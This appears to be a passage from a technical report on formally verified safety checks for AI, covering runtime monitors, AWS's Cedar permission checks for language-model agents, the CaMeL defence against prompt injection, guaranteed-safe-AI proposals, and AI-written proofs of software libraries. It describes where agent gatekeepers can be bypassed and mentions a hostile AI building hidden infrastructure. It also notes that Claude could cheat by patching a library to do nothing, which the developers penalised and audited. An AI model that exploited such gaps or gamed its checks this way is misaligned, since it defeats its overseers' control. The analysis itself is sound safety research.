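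A runtime monitor avoids this obstacle because its proof is the same whether the network has 270 neurons or 270 billion. Proving the network itself safe has the advantage that the system never has to interrupt it. Repeating that proof after retraining also takes little human labour, because a computer reruns the solver for some hours and the proof about motion stays the same.

### Sensors and models

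Developers rely on the same formula whether they prove the network or monitor it, and the formula depends on measurements. Jeannin and colleagues assume that ACAS X has the exact position and speed of its own aircraft and the other one. They also assume that neither aircraft turns and that the other one keeps a constant vertical speed. They defend this by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. The 2021 study of ACAS X relaxed part of the assumption by letting both pilots make decisions independently, which required a different kind of model and new proofs.

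The small robot's distance sensor was accurate to within 3 centimetres and detected about 94 percent of obstacles. Bohrer and colleagues allowed for the inaccuracy by stopping the robot about 3 centimetres early. Neither of their monitors would catch a larger constant error, such as a sensor that always reads 10 centimetres too high. That sensor would still read 10 centimetres when the robot touched the obstacle, and the first monitor brakes only at 5.5. The readings would also shrink at the expected rate as the robot approached, so the second monitor would not raise an alarm.

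A proof of the code cannot remove this risk, and more capable proof-writing would not help much, because someone has to measure how good the sensor is. The models described here are also about as simple as models of the physical world get, with one or two moving objects and a few numbers for each. A model of a whole society or ecosystem, which some proposals for safe AI would need, would be much harder to test against reality.

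### The price of caution

Developers who are unsure of a number can choose a pessimistic value. In the braking example, a monitor that always used the wet-road value would be safe on both wet and dry roads. But it would require 25 metres instead of 17 on a dry road, so the car would brake earlier than necessary on most days.

The ACAS X proof has to assume the worst about what the pilot does before reacting to an instruction, which may include climbing or descending faster. With the longest delay tested, the permissive condition had 32 million counterexamples if the pilot did almost nothing before reacting. It had 899 million, or 28 times as many, if the pilot might accelerate at half of *g*. Jeannin and colleagues concede that such an acceleration may be unrealistic. A monitor built on that assumption would interrupt pilots over dangers that rarely arise, and the designers of ACAS X had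 penalized interruptions because pilots may not accept a system that interrupts them too often.

Early braking and needless warnings are tolerable in small numbers, but a fallback can also be dangerous. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because its monitor cannot confirm that continuing is safe may cause the kind of accident the monitor was meant to prevent. The model with one car and a wall cannot represent this danger because it includes no traffic behind the car.

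A less cautious monitor usually needs a longer proof. To allow for later corrections, Jeannin and colleagues had to add an upper limit on how fast the aircraft climbs, then a condition that holds for a limited time, and finally a combination of the two with a follow-up instruction. Their first set of inequalities distinguishes six cases, and the numbering reaches sixteen by the end of the paper. Bohrer and colleagues let the simulated car temporarily exceed a speed limit if it could slow down before the end of the stretch. The controller then broke the rules less often, but the proof was harder than it would have been with a limit that always applied.

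The size of a monitor's proof therefore depends partly on how much interference its users will tolerate. One short formula was enough for the robot in front of an obstacle because stopping early did no harm. An airline would not accept such a simple rule, and the proof for ACAS X grew as the researchers tried to distinguish real dangers from false alarms.

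## Cedar: a proved permission check for the actions of language-model agents

A language model only produces text. To let it do office work, developers connect it to tools, ordinary programs that read files, send emails or make payments. The model and its tools together are called an agent. The model outputs a proposed action, such as paying $90 to a certain account, and a tool carries it out. A wrapper between the two can allow or block each action.

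A permission check decides who may do what to which object, so it doesn't need the model of motion that the monitors for aircraft and robots needed. Ordinary software has made such checks for decades. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, created a language called Cedar for writing permissions and proved several facts about how Cedar reaches its decisions. AWS designed Cedar for applications with human users, but since December 2025 it has also offered Cedar as a way to control which actions AI agents may take.

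### How Cedar decides a request

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant make payments of up to $100. In Cedar, the policy could look like this:

```
permit(
    principal == Agent::"assistant",
    action == Action::"Pay",
    resource
) when { context.amount <= 100 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request. The resource is what the request acts on, here the account that would receive the money. The context holds other details, such as the amount. This policy doesn't name a resource, so it applies to every recipient. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives a similar agent policy that permits refunds of less than 200 for users with a certain role.

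Policies can also forbid requests. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit policy matches it and no forbid policy does (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024, *How We Built Cedar*). The company could add a policy that forbids payments to foreign accounts, which would override the first policy without anyone having to edit it.

If evaluating a policy causes an error, for example because it looks up an attribute that doesn't exist, Cedar ignores the policy. This is safe for a permit policy, because the request only loses one possible reason to be allowed, but less safe for a forbid policy, because the ban disappears. Cedar therefore comes with a validator, which checks policies before use against a list of the application's objects and their attributes. It would catch a misspelling of "amount" in a forbid policy.

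AWS deliberately kept the language small. Policies can compare numbers, match patterns in text and test whether someone belongs to a group, but they have no general loops and cannot change data. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains that these limits make decisions fast and let a solver answer questions about every possible request. They also prevent Cedar policies from determining whether a payment is sensible.

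### What AWS proved, and how much work it took

AWS wrote a simple version of Cedar in Lean, which Disselkoen and colleagues call a model. They proved seven properties of it:

1. If any forbid policy matches a request, the Lean model denies the request.
2. If no permit policy matches, it denies the request.
3. If it allows a request, some permit policy matched.
4. The order of the policies, and any duplicates, make no difference.
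5. Cedar can skip the policies that its index marks as irrelevant without changing the decision.
6. A policy that the validator accepts never causes a type error, such as comparing a name with a number.
7. Every evaluation finishes.

The first three properties only limit what Cedar may allow. A program that denied everything would satisfy them, just as a compiler that always returned an error would satisfy CompCert's theorem. This matters little in practice, because the Lean code that combines the policies is only a few lines long and clearly allows some requests. Property 6 has a more important gap, because the validator cannot rule out every error. A policy may still refer to an object missing from the application's data or do arithmetic that overflows.

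The table gives the sizes in lines. The evaluator works out whether a single policy matches, and the authorizer combines the results.

| Component | Lean model | Lean proofs | Production code in Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets and maps | 244 | 681 | – |
| Evaluator and authorizer | 897 | 347 | 4,877 |
| Validator | 532 | 4,686 | 6,702 |
| Parser | – | – | 4,114 |
| Total | 1,673 | 5,714 | 15,693 |

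The evaluator and authorizer, which make the decisions, needed only 347 lines of proof. One reason is that the Lean evaluator itself defines what a policy means, so there was no separate specification for it to satisfy. Another reason is that Cedar keeps no state between requests and computes each answer from the policies, the request and some data. The Cedar team therefore had almost no invariants about changing data to prove, while the seL4 team spent most of its effort on such invariants.

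The validator's proof was the largest. According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, it took 18 person-days, or about 260 lines a day, which is three to four times the seL4 group's pace. However, the Cedar team's notes on the move to Lean describe an earlier proof of the same property in Dafny, a language that relies on an automated solver. The 18 days therefore probably leave out much of the work of finding the argument. The Dafny proof was about 2,000 lines long, so the solver seems to have cut the length by a bit more than half, while Heiser guessed at a fivefold reduction.

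### The production code has no proof

AWS runs the Rust program, but all seven theorems are about the Lean model. To check that the two agree, AWS runs both on randomly generated policies, data and requests and compares the answers. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean* about 100 million comparisons a night, and AWS releases no version of Cedar until the Lean model, proofs and comparisons are up to date. Pant (2026) points out in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that this checks a sample of inputs and does not prove that the two programs always agree.

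Disselkoen and colleagues considered two ways to get a proof about the running code. The first was to write all of Cedar in Lean and deploy that. The Lean model was fast enough, taking about 5 microseconds per test compared with 7 for the Rust program, but few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and faults would be hard to trace through the C code it generates. The second was to prove the Rust code correct directly, but in 2024 they judged that the available tools could not handle much of Rust's standard library and sometimes had trouble with large programs.

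Those tools have improved. Chen and colleagues used one of them, Verus, to prove the Atmosphere kernel correct. At their rate of 1.5 person-years for about 6,000 lines, proving Cedar's evaluator and authorizer in Rust would take a little over one person-year. This very rough estimate gives some idea of how much effort AWS saved by testing instead.

Random tests found 21 bugs, ten of them through comparisons with the Lean model, and work on the proofs found four more. Sometimes the error was in the Lean model. For example, it rejected a valid form of internet address that the Rust program accepted.

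But the tests also missed bugs. In one case, the Rust evaluator implemented "in" incorrectly. Many permissions depend on this operator, which tests whether someone belongs to a group. The random generator never produced an input that exposed the mistake. The developers have fixed it, but a proof about the Rust code would have ruled it out.

If the random inputs resembled real requests, 100 million agreements in a row would give 95 percent confidence that the two programs disagree on fewer than 3 requests in 100 million. However, the program that generates the inputs is biased. At one stage, more than a third of the conditions it produced were simply "true" or "false". An AI agent's requests could also be unusual in ways that nobody thought to generate. Random testing cannot cover every possible request, as the proof of the car's monitor did for every command.

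### Proved tools for checking policies

A company's policies can be wrong even if Cedar applies them perfectly. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing application has a policy that lets people view their own photos and any public ones. A developer splits it into three simpler policies, one of which forbids access to private photos. Forbid policies override permit policies, so owners can no longer see their own private photos, even though the new set looks equivalent to the original. Cedar's analysis tool translates both versions into formulas, and a solver searches for a request that one version allows and the other denies.

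The translation has a proof too. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) reports 505 logged hours on 21,747 lines of proof and 158 on the Lean programs. Of the 158 hours, 47 went into the link to the solver, which has no proof. Excluding those 47 hours, proving took about 4.5 times as long as writing the programs. This is close to seL4's verification burden of about 5, although Torlak wrote lines of proof four or five times as fast as the seL4 group did. The projects are so different that the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the ratio of proving time to writing time carries over between projects better than line counts do.

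Torlak first tried to prove the translation correct in a single argument. It reached about 8,000 lines for only part of Cedar and was hard to maintain. The second attempt split the problem in two. Let *P* be a policy and *U* a request with some details left unknown, and let "fill" mean replacing each unknown with a particular value. Then:

fill(translate(*P*, *U*)) = translate(*P*, fill(*U*)) = Cedar's answer for *P* on fill(*U*)

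The first equation means that filling in the unknowns before the translation gives the same result as filling them in afterward. The second means that the translation of a fully known request gives the same answer as Cedar. Torlak proved each fact separately for every basic operation. The theorem about the whole translation then took four lines, and later proofs could reuse the results for the basic operations.

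The reuse made later work quick. Torlak wrote and proved five kinds of analysis in one working day. When Cedar gained a set of date and time functions, a developer who was new to Lean extended the proved translation in eight days. Another feature, which lets policies use labels attached to objects, took four days. By comparison, adding reply capabilities to seL4 took about a person-year of proof work.

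### Cedar in front of AI agents

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents. The agents' tool calls pass through a gateway, where Cedar allows or denies each one. AWS first released this feature as a preview on 2 December 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*, 2025) and made it generally available on 3 March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the feature works outside the agent's code, so a security team can change the rules without changing the agent. A company can also replace the language model and keep the same policies.

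Customers can write policies in plain English and have a language model convert them into Cedar, so a learned component may draft the wrapper's specification. AWS says that when a customer attaches policies to a gateway, an automatic analysis checks the whole set for conflicts, redundant rules and unintended outcomes, and rejects the set if it finds an error. This should catch a permit policy that can never apply, but it is unlikely to catch a limit of $1,000 that should have been $100. That policy is consistent, so somebody still has to read it to find the mistake.

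Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy now supports Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2026) reports that in June 2026 AWS let these policies work with Bedrock Guardrails, its filters for harmful or sensitive content. Cedar's theorems don't make these filters more accurate, so a decision that depends on a filter is no more reliable than the filter.

### A correct decision about the wrong payment

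Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay $90 to a plumber called Maria Lopez, but the assistant proposes a payment to Mario Lopez, whose account the company also has on file. Under the policy above, the principal is the assistant, the action is a payment, and 90 is not more than 100. No forbid policy applies, so Cedar allows the payment. Cedar has applied the policy correctly, but the money goes to the wrong person. If Maria's bill had been $110, Cedar would have blocked a correct payment to her.

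If this is the company's only policy, the theorem guarantees the following:

Whatever the application data, the Lean model allows a request only if the principal is the assistant, the action is "Pay", and the number in the amount field is at most 100.

The guarantee doesn't mention who should receive the money. It also concerns a number in a request, not dollars leaving an account. For the policy to limit real payments to $100, several other things have to be true:

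1. The Rust program gives the same answer as the Lean model. Random testing supports this but does not prove it.
2. The agent has no other way to make a payment. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes checks on traffic that goes through the gateway, so the company has to make sure that all of it does. On a single machine, a proved kernel such as seL4 could provide this isolation.
3. The request describes the action truthfully. If the field contains 90, the payment tool must send 90 dollars, not 90 of some other currency, and to the account that the request names.
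4. The system identifies the principal correctly, and any other data that the policies use is accurate and up to date.
5. The payment tool runs only after Cedar has allowed the request.
6. The policy is the one the company meant to write. If it also relies on forbid policies, none of them fails with an error.

Lean's proof checker, the Rust compiler and the hardware must also work correctly, but these are probably the safest assumptions. Most of the other assumptions depend on how each customer sets up its own tools, so AWS cannot prove them once for all customers.

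A stricter policy would help only partly. The company could limit payments to approved accounts, which would keep money from going to strangers, but Maria and Mario might both be approved. It could instead require the recipient to be the person the user meant. Cedar can compare the recipient with a field naming that person, but something has to fill in that field. If the language model does, it may make the same mistake in both fields. If the user picks the recipient from a menu, the field is reliable, but the user has to do part of the assistant's job.

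The policy also limits each payment separately. Cedar stores nothing between requests, so to enforce a daily limit, the application would have to keep a running total and include it in every request. The code that keeps the total would need its own proof.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon previewed another service, AWS Greenlight, which turns a company's guidelines for its agents into formal rules and uses mathematical proof to check that the agents will follow them. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) calls these rules "unbreakable". Even unbreakable rules don't prevent actions they allow, and the payment to Mario broke no rule.

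### How many tasks a restricted agent can still do

A permission check that rejects too many actions makes an agent useless. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) measures how much work an agent can still do under CaMeL, a stricter design than Cedar's. CaMeL is meant to stop text that an agent reads, such as an email, from acting as instructions.

In CaMeL, a language model turns the user's request into a short program before it sees any emails, files or web pages. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every tool call. A second language model can extract details such as dates from documents, but it cannot call tools.

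Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 70 tools. A typical task is to count the user's appointments for the day. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an agent without these restrictions.

The loss would have been larger without some extra preparation. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's result before deciding what to do with it. CaMeL has to write the code that handles the result before seeing it, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, reports that the standard tool descriptions in two benchmarks lacked this information. The researchers, like the original CaMeL team, had to add it to get reasonable performance, and they consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools. That seems fair for 70 tools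 that rarely change, but a company whose tools change every week would have to keep updating the descriptions.

The seven points are not an estimate for Cedar, because Cedar lets the agent plan as it goes and only rejects individual actions. Depending on how strict the policy is, an agent might lose almost none of its usefulness or most of it. CaMeL's results also differ greatly between tasks, which the average doesn't show. Counting today's appointments is easy to plan in advance, but doing what a manager's email asks is not, because the plan depends on an email that the planning model is not allowed to read.

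## Guaranteed safe AI: what the proposals would require to be specified and proved

Cedar's theorems cover the number in a payment request, but not the payment's effects on people. Some researchers want to prove more, up to a guarantee that a highly capable AI system will not harm people. Their proposals are called guaranteed safe AI. The researchers expect AI to write most of the proofs, so deciding what to prove may be the harder job.

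### Finding proofs and checking them

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, fits in 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length. People could therefore let an untrusted AI search for proofs, much as CompCert lets an unproved program search for a colouring. They would keep control of the specification and would not let the AI write the checker.

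On this view, long proofs become manageable if the AI can break them up. If each step of a proof offers two choices, a 40-step proof has 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about 1.1 trillion. If the AI first guesses the right halfway statement, it needs two 20-step proofs, with 2²⁰ + 2²⁰ candidates, or about 2.1 million. But this count leaves out the work of finding the halfway statement. In proofs about software, that statement is often an invariant, and invariants took more than half of the proof work on seL4.

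In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro called the work behind seL4 a "gargantuan effort" and acknowledged that no AI could yet verify code well enough for their plan. Claude's proofs of 123 software libraries have since narrowed that gap.

One guaranteed safe AI proposal describes a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, order the DNA from a laboratory and spread the virus by drone. The proposal would require every machine in this chain, including the chips that run the design software, to run only after its checker has accepted a proof. These proofs would differ greatly in difficulty. A drone might only need to check a cryptographic signature, but the design software would need a proof that a new molecule is safe for humans.

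They also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that holds in every possible case has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of its safety exists, some sequence of events must make it unsafe, and a capable AI may find that sequence. The argument works for a mathematical description of a computer, but it puts no useful limit on the length of the proof. Someone could in principle prove a laptop safe by checking its states one at a time, but this would take far longer than the age of the universe.

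### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the proposals a common structure. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model takes the current state of the surroundings and a proposed action, and returns the possible next states with their probabilities. If nobody knows a probability exactly, the model can return a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. The specification assigns a number from 0 to 1 to an AI system's behaviour in a given world model. For the car approaching a wall, that number could be the probability that the car never hits it. The verifier calculates or bounds the number, and the system passes if the result falls within a permitted range. Ideally, the public would help decide how much risk to permit.

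Each component can be more or less rigorous. The table gives some of the levels that Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
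| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated tests that adapt to the system's responses | 10: a proved limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The proposals call for a verifier of at least level 8, at which testers know how much of the range of possible cases remains untested. But a good verifier cannot make up for a poor world model. If the world model is a trained simulator that nobody can read (level 1 for world models), even a flawless proof only establishes what would happen in the simulator.

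They place hand-written models at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because level 4 requires formal verification against the laws of physics. The car's stopping-distance model is hand-written, but its braking rate is only an assumption about the road.

### Proving the network, replacing it or wrapping it

Some versions of the proposal would prove facts about the learned component itself, as Teuber and colleagues did for small aircraft networks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest analysing a simplified description of the network to make such proofs easier. Someone then has to show that the description covers everything the network might do.

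Tegmark and Omohundro would mostly replace the network with ordinary code. They argue that neural networks succeed because they learn well, not because of how they run, so a conventional program could carry out a learned method just as fast. An AI could write that program from its own knowledge, or a second AI could extract it through mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings. They acknowledge that an AI able to turn all its knowledge into code might already be as capable as a person, and by then it could be too late.

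Replacing the network would also make the old cost records a poor guide, because nobody knows how long a program replacing a large language model would be. Dalrymple and colleagues give a reason to expect it to be long. The rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is far more complicated. Similarly, a readable model of a system's surroundings may be much simpler than a readable program that acts skilfully in them.

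Other designs leave the network as it is and check what it proposes. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition does not depend on how developers built the AI or whether anyone can interpret it. The monitors for aircraft and robots already check proposed actions, but a more ambitious wrapper could require the AI to submit a safety proof with each action. The wrapper would then only need to check the proof, and a proof checker can stay at a few hundred lines however complicated the actions become. This would not shrink the specification or the world model, which are both part of the trusted base.

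Of these designs, the wrapper has the best practical record. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that runtime monitoring is the only approach to verifying language-model agents that has been demonstrated in production. The guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only one or a few steps. In one of the studies, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead agents to finish their tasks safely.

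### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple later directed a programme on these ideas, Safeguarded AI, at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The programme began in mid-2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper", a wrapper in this report's sense.

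ARIA has since changed both parts of the plan. It had set aside £18 million for machine-learning research, partly to develop AI that could use the programme's tools, but it cancelled that research and moved the money into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now puts more weight on making society harder to attack.

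The tools should let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs together, while a small human team reviews the parts that matter most. Ammann expects those parts to be the specifications and assumptions, since they are what people must still trust once machines write and check the proofs.

One tool would handle "neural certificates". A certificate is a mathematical object that proves something about a system and is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example, a Lyapunov function, gives every state of a system a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the number keeps falling until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there. An AI could learn such a function for a power grid under a neural controller, and a small checker could confirm that it has the required property.

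The intended test domains include secure software and hardware, energy grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design. For physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller with a monitor and a backup controller, which is the Simplex architecture again. But cybersecurity comes first, and Dalrymple's favoured demonstration in late 2025 was a firewall, proved correct, for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Connections in these systems used to run over dedicated wires and now often run over the internet.

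This choice has a precedent in HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which proved components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew. The 2026 plan relies on such earlier successes and does not report a proved grid controller or supply chain of its own. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all the money for tools but still had some to award for applications, and its programme runs until the end of 2027.

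### Balancing a grid, screening DNA and giving advice

Grid balancing shows how much a narrow task would require. Electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. If a power station fails, the other generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. In Britain the frequency should stay within half a hertz of 50. When a station producing *P* gigawatts fails, the frequency at first falls by

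50*P*/(2*E*) hertz per second,

where *E* is the energy stored in the spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds. Suppose *E* is 200 and a one-gigawatt station fails. The frequency falls by 0.125 hertz per second and, if nothing else responds, reaches 49.5 after four seconds. If an AI proposes to save money by switching off half of the spinning generators, *E* drops to 100 and the grid has only two seconds. A monitor could reject any plan whose reserves cannot respond in time. As with the car, the test is whether the system could still recover.

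Two broader tasks, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preventing harmful advice, come from Dalrymple and colleagues. The grid column in this table is only a sketch, as are some details in the other two columns.

| | Balancing a grid | Screening DNA orders | Giving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Frequency and voltage stay within limits, no line is overloaded, and reserves can cover the largest single failure | No order could help anyone make a pathogen, toxic chemical or other harmful substance, and beneficial orders go through | No answer harms anyone |
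| World model | Generators, lines and storage, how frequency responds to a shortage, and ranges for demand, weather and breakdowns | How molecular structures cause disease, and what a customer could make from an order, alone or combined with others | The user's health, situation and beliefs, what the user will do with the answer, and how other people will react |
| Measurements | Frequency, voltage, flows and the state of each power station | The sequence, and facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply | Mostly private or unknown |
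| Fallback | Call on reserves or disconnect some customers | Refuse the order | Decline to answer |

seL4's abstract specification takes 4,900 lines to describe everything the kernel does. The rules for the grid could be shorter, since they only describe what must not happen, and one rule about overloading applies to every line in the country. The thousands of lines and generators would be entries in a database, not separate rules. With equations for each type of equipment, the rules and the world model together might take a few thousand lines. That is a guess, but it puts the task within the range of systems that people have specified before.

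No such estimate makes sense for advice. "No answer harms anyone" fits on one line, but it is enormous by Matichuk and colleagues' measure because it depends on definitions of harm, of people and of much of what people do. The seL4 team could also decide what a capability was and write it down, because they had designed the kernel. A definition of harm depends partly on how the human body works, which biologists have to find out by experiment.

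A narrower rule makes DNA screening much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues say that building a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens needs no complex specification. A checker could compare each order with a list of banned sequences, and proving the checker correct might take no more work than proving Cedar's evaluator correct. Experts would still have to compile the list, and no proof would show that it was complete, since a list of known pathogens could miss a new one. The synthesiser could instead make only sequences from an approved list, but then it would reject most orders for new research.

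### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used a formal tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. According to one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

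Dickson also takes supporters of the approach to be promising a failure rate of zero. Martínez-Suñé replies that the specification can itself allow some probability of harm, so the guarantee may be a limit on risk. This is a fair correction, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include doubts about the world model in that limit. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone proves a system safe relative to the model for *n* steps, then the system stays safe in reality with probability at least

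(1 − ε)ⁿ.

The result depends heavily on *n*. Suppose a grid controller acts once a second and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong each time. The formula guarantees a probability of safety of about 92 percent over a day, but only 7 percent over a 30-day month. The real figure could be much higher, because a wrong prediction doesn't always cause an accident. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and then checking it again. This helps if people use that time to correct the model, but reapproving an unchanged model each day doesn't improve the monthly figure.

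Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also point out that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing alone, though explicit assumptions can still be false. They further argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument seems weaker, because a verifier needs a model that covers every plan it approves, which is more than an attacker needs to make one plan work, and people may be unable to read the AI's own model.

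Dickson finds the largest gap in biology. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, made of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and predicting what a new virus would do to it might require simulating years. Collecting the data would also be hard. Google's map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

Dickson's objection about DNA applies to the worked example in Dalrymple and colleagues, which requires an AI that can verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications is below a set limit. A commenter on Dickson's essay calls the DNA example a straw man, on the grounds that the proposals would only block certain dangerous sequences. Some passages in Dalrymple and colleagues do describe this narrower version, and the objection doesn't apply to it because it leaves the biology to whoever compiles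 the list of dangerous sequences.

A model can also be deliberately cautious, listing everything a person might do rather than predicting what they will do. The verifier then requires safety in every case. This works for a pedestrian near a slow car, because the car can stop whichever way the pedestrian steps. It fails for advice, because if the model allows a listener to respond in any way at all, almost any answer could lead to harm, and the monitor has to reject everything. To allow useful answers, the model must rule out some responses, which requires a theory of human psychology. A critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann's defence of the approach, asks how anyone could model human psychology cautiously, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

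A correct proof may not describe the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how the buyer of a DNA synthesiser could know that its circuits match the proof and contain no back door, and concludes that proofs about physical devices would need continual inspections. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when someone tampers with it. This could make inspections easier, but the tamper sensors would also need guarantees.

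### Harm without an agreed definition

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that gives each outcome a value from 0 to 1 and sets a default, the value a person could normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a man with chest pain asks a chatbot what to do. It recommends an antacid, and his outcome is worth 0.4. If it had told him to call an ambulance, his outcome would have been worth 0.8. The advice harmed him if the default is set at 0.7, but not if it is set at 0.3 on the grounds that he would otherwise have ignored the pain. Somebody has to choose the default and the values, and the world model has to predict what the man would have done after different advice. The paper calls its definition a starting point and says it would be hard to apply in a complex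 world model.

Misinformation is no easier to define. Dickson notes that a genuine photograph can mislead when shown out of context. Developers can choose a measurable substitute, such as whether a statement contradicts a reference work, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable AI optimises against it.

They hope that AI can help with specifications too, by drafting them, criticising them and finding cases where two drafts conflict. Finding conflicts seems the most promising use, because people can often judge a concrete case without being able to state the general rule. However, *Toward Safe LLM Agents* finds that machine translations from plain language into formal specifications usually follow the formal language's grammar but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof built on one may give false confidence.

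In 2024 Dickson predicted that AI would give major support to these methods only once it was superintelligent, if ever. AI-written proofs have since shown part of that prediction to be wrong. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, and saw modelling and specification as the main difficulty. There is much less evidence of progress in those areas.

Some harms are hard to specify even when no people or molecules are involved. A commenter on Dickson's essay imagines a program that sends ordinary requests to a database server on the internet and triggers an unknown bug. To prove that the program never does this, its developers would need a specification covering every other system it might reach.

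In reply to critics, Omohundro describes a more limited goal, making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI. The owners of a database would prove that no sequence of requests can break it, and nobody would have to prove every other program harmless. The June 2026 survey of formal-methods experts by Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving also concerns infrastructure, and the question, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), is whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the systems on which AI runs. Such proofs concern software that people designed, as with seL4, and don't require a definition of harm to a person.

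They also protect only the systems they cover. Another commenter on Dickson's essay points out that a hostile AI could build its own hidden infrastructure. Omohundro agrees that this is potentially a huge problem, and says his long-term designs would need every AI to run on a single proved infrastructure.

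## Claude's proofs of 123 software libraries: what AI-written proofs cost

In October 2026, Anthropic published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs call for common jobs such as reading a file format. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and its AI model Claude wrote the proofs. They total about 180 million lines (Smith 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), roughly a thousand times the length of seL4's hand-written proof. But each theorem is far weaker than seL4's, because it establishes only that one particular test of a library never crashes.

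### From a test to a theorem

Developers often test a library by fuzzing it, or feeding it huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. They write a fuzz harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Many open-source projects maintain harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. Anthropic and Theorem reused these harnesses as specifications, so nobody had to write new specifications.

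Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, an outside account from the National University of Singapore, describe the procedure:

1. A compiler combines the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor. It adds checks that make the program crash as soon as it does something invalid, such as reading outside its memory. Without them, the program might read the wrong data and carry on, and a theorem about crashes would miss the error.
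2. A tool joins this program to a mathematical model of the processor and of Linux, and generates the theorem automatically.
3. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq checks it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

The theorem covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. For each, the program ends normally, with no invalid memory access and no failed check, regardless of how the operating system responds or where it places the program in memory. Raising the limit would require regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

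Some harnesses test for more than crashes. For example, a harness for a compression library might compress the input, decompress it, and deliberately crash if the result differs from the original. Proving that this harness never crashes also proves that compression loses no data.

Claude could cheat in the fourth step, because a program that does nothing never crashes. So the developers penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

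Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses (the project calls them entry points) and found hundreds of bugs. Some of the bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate.

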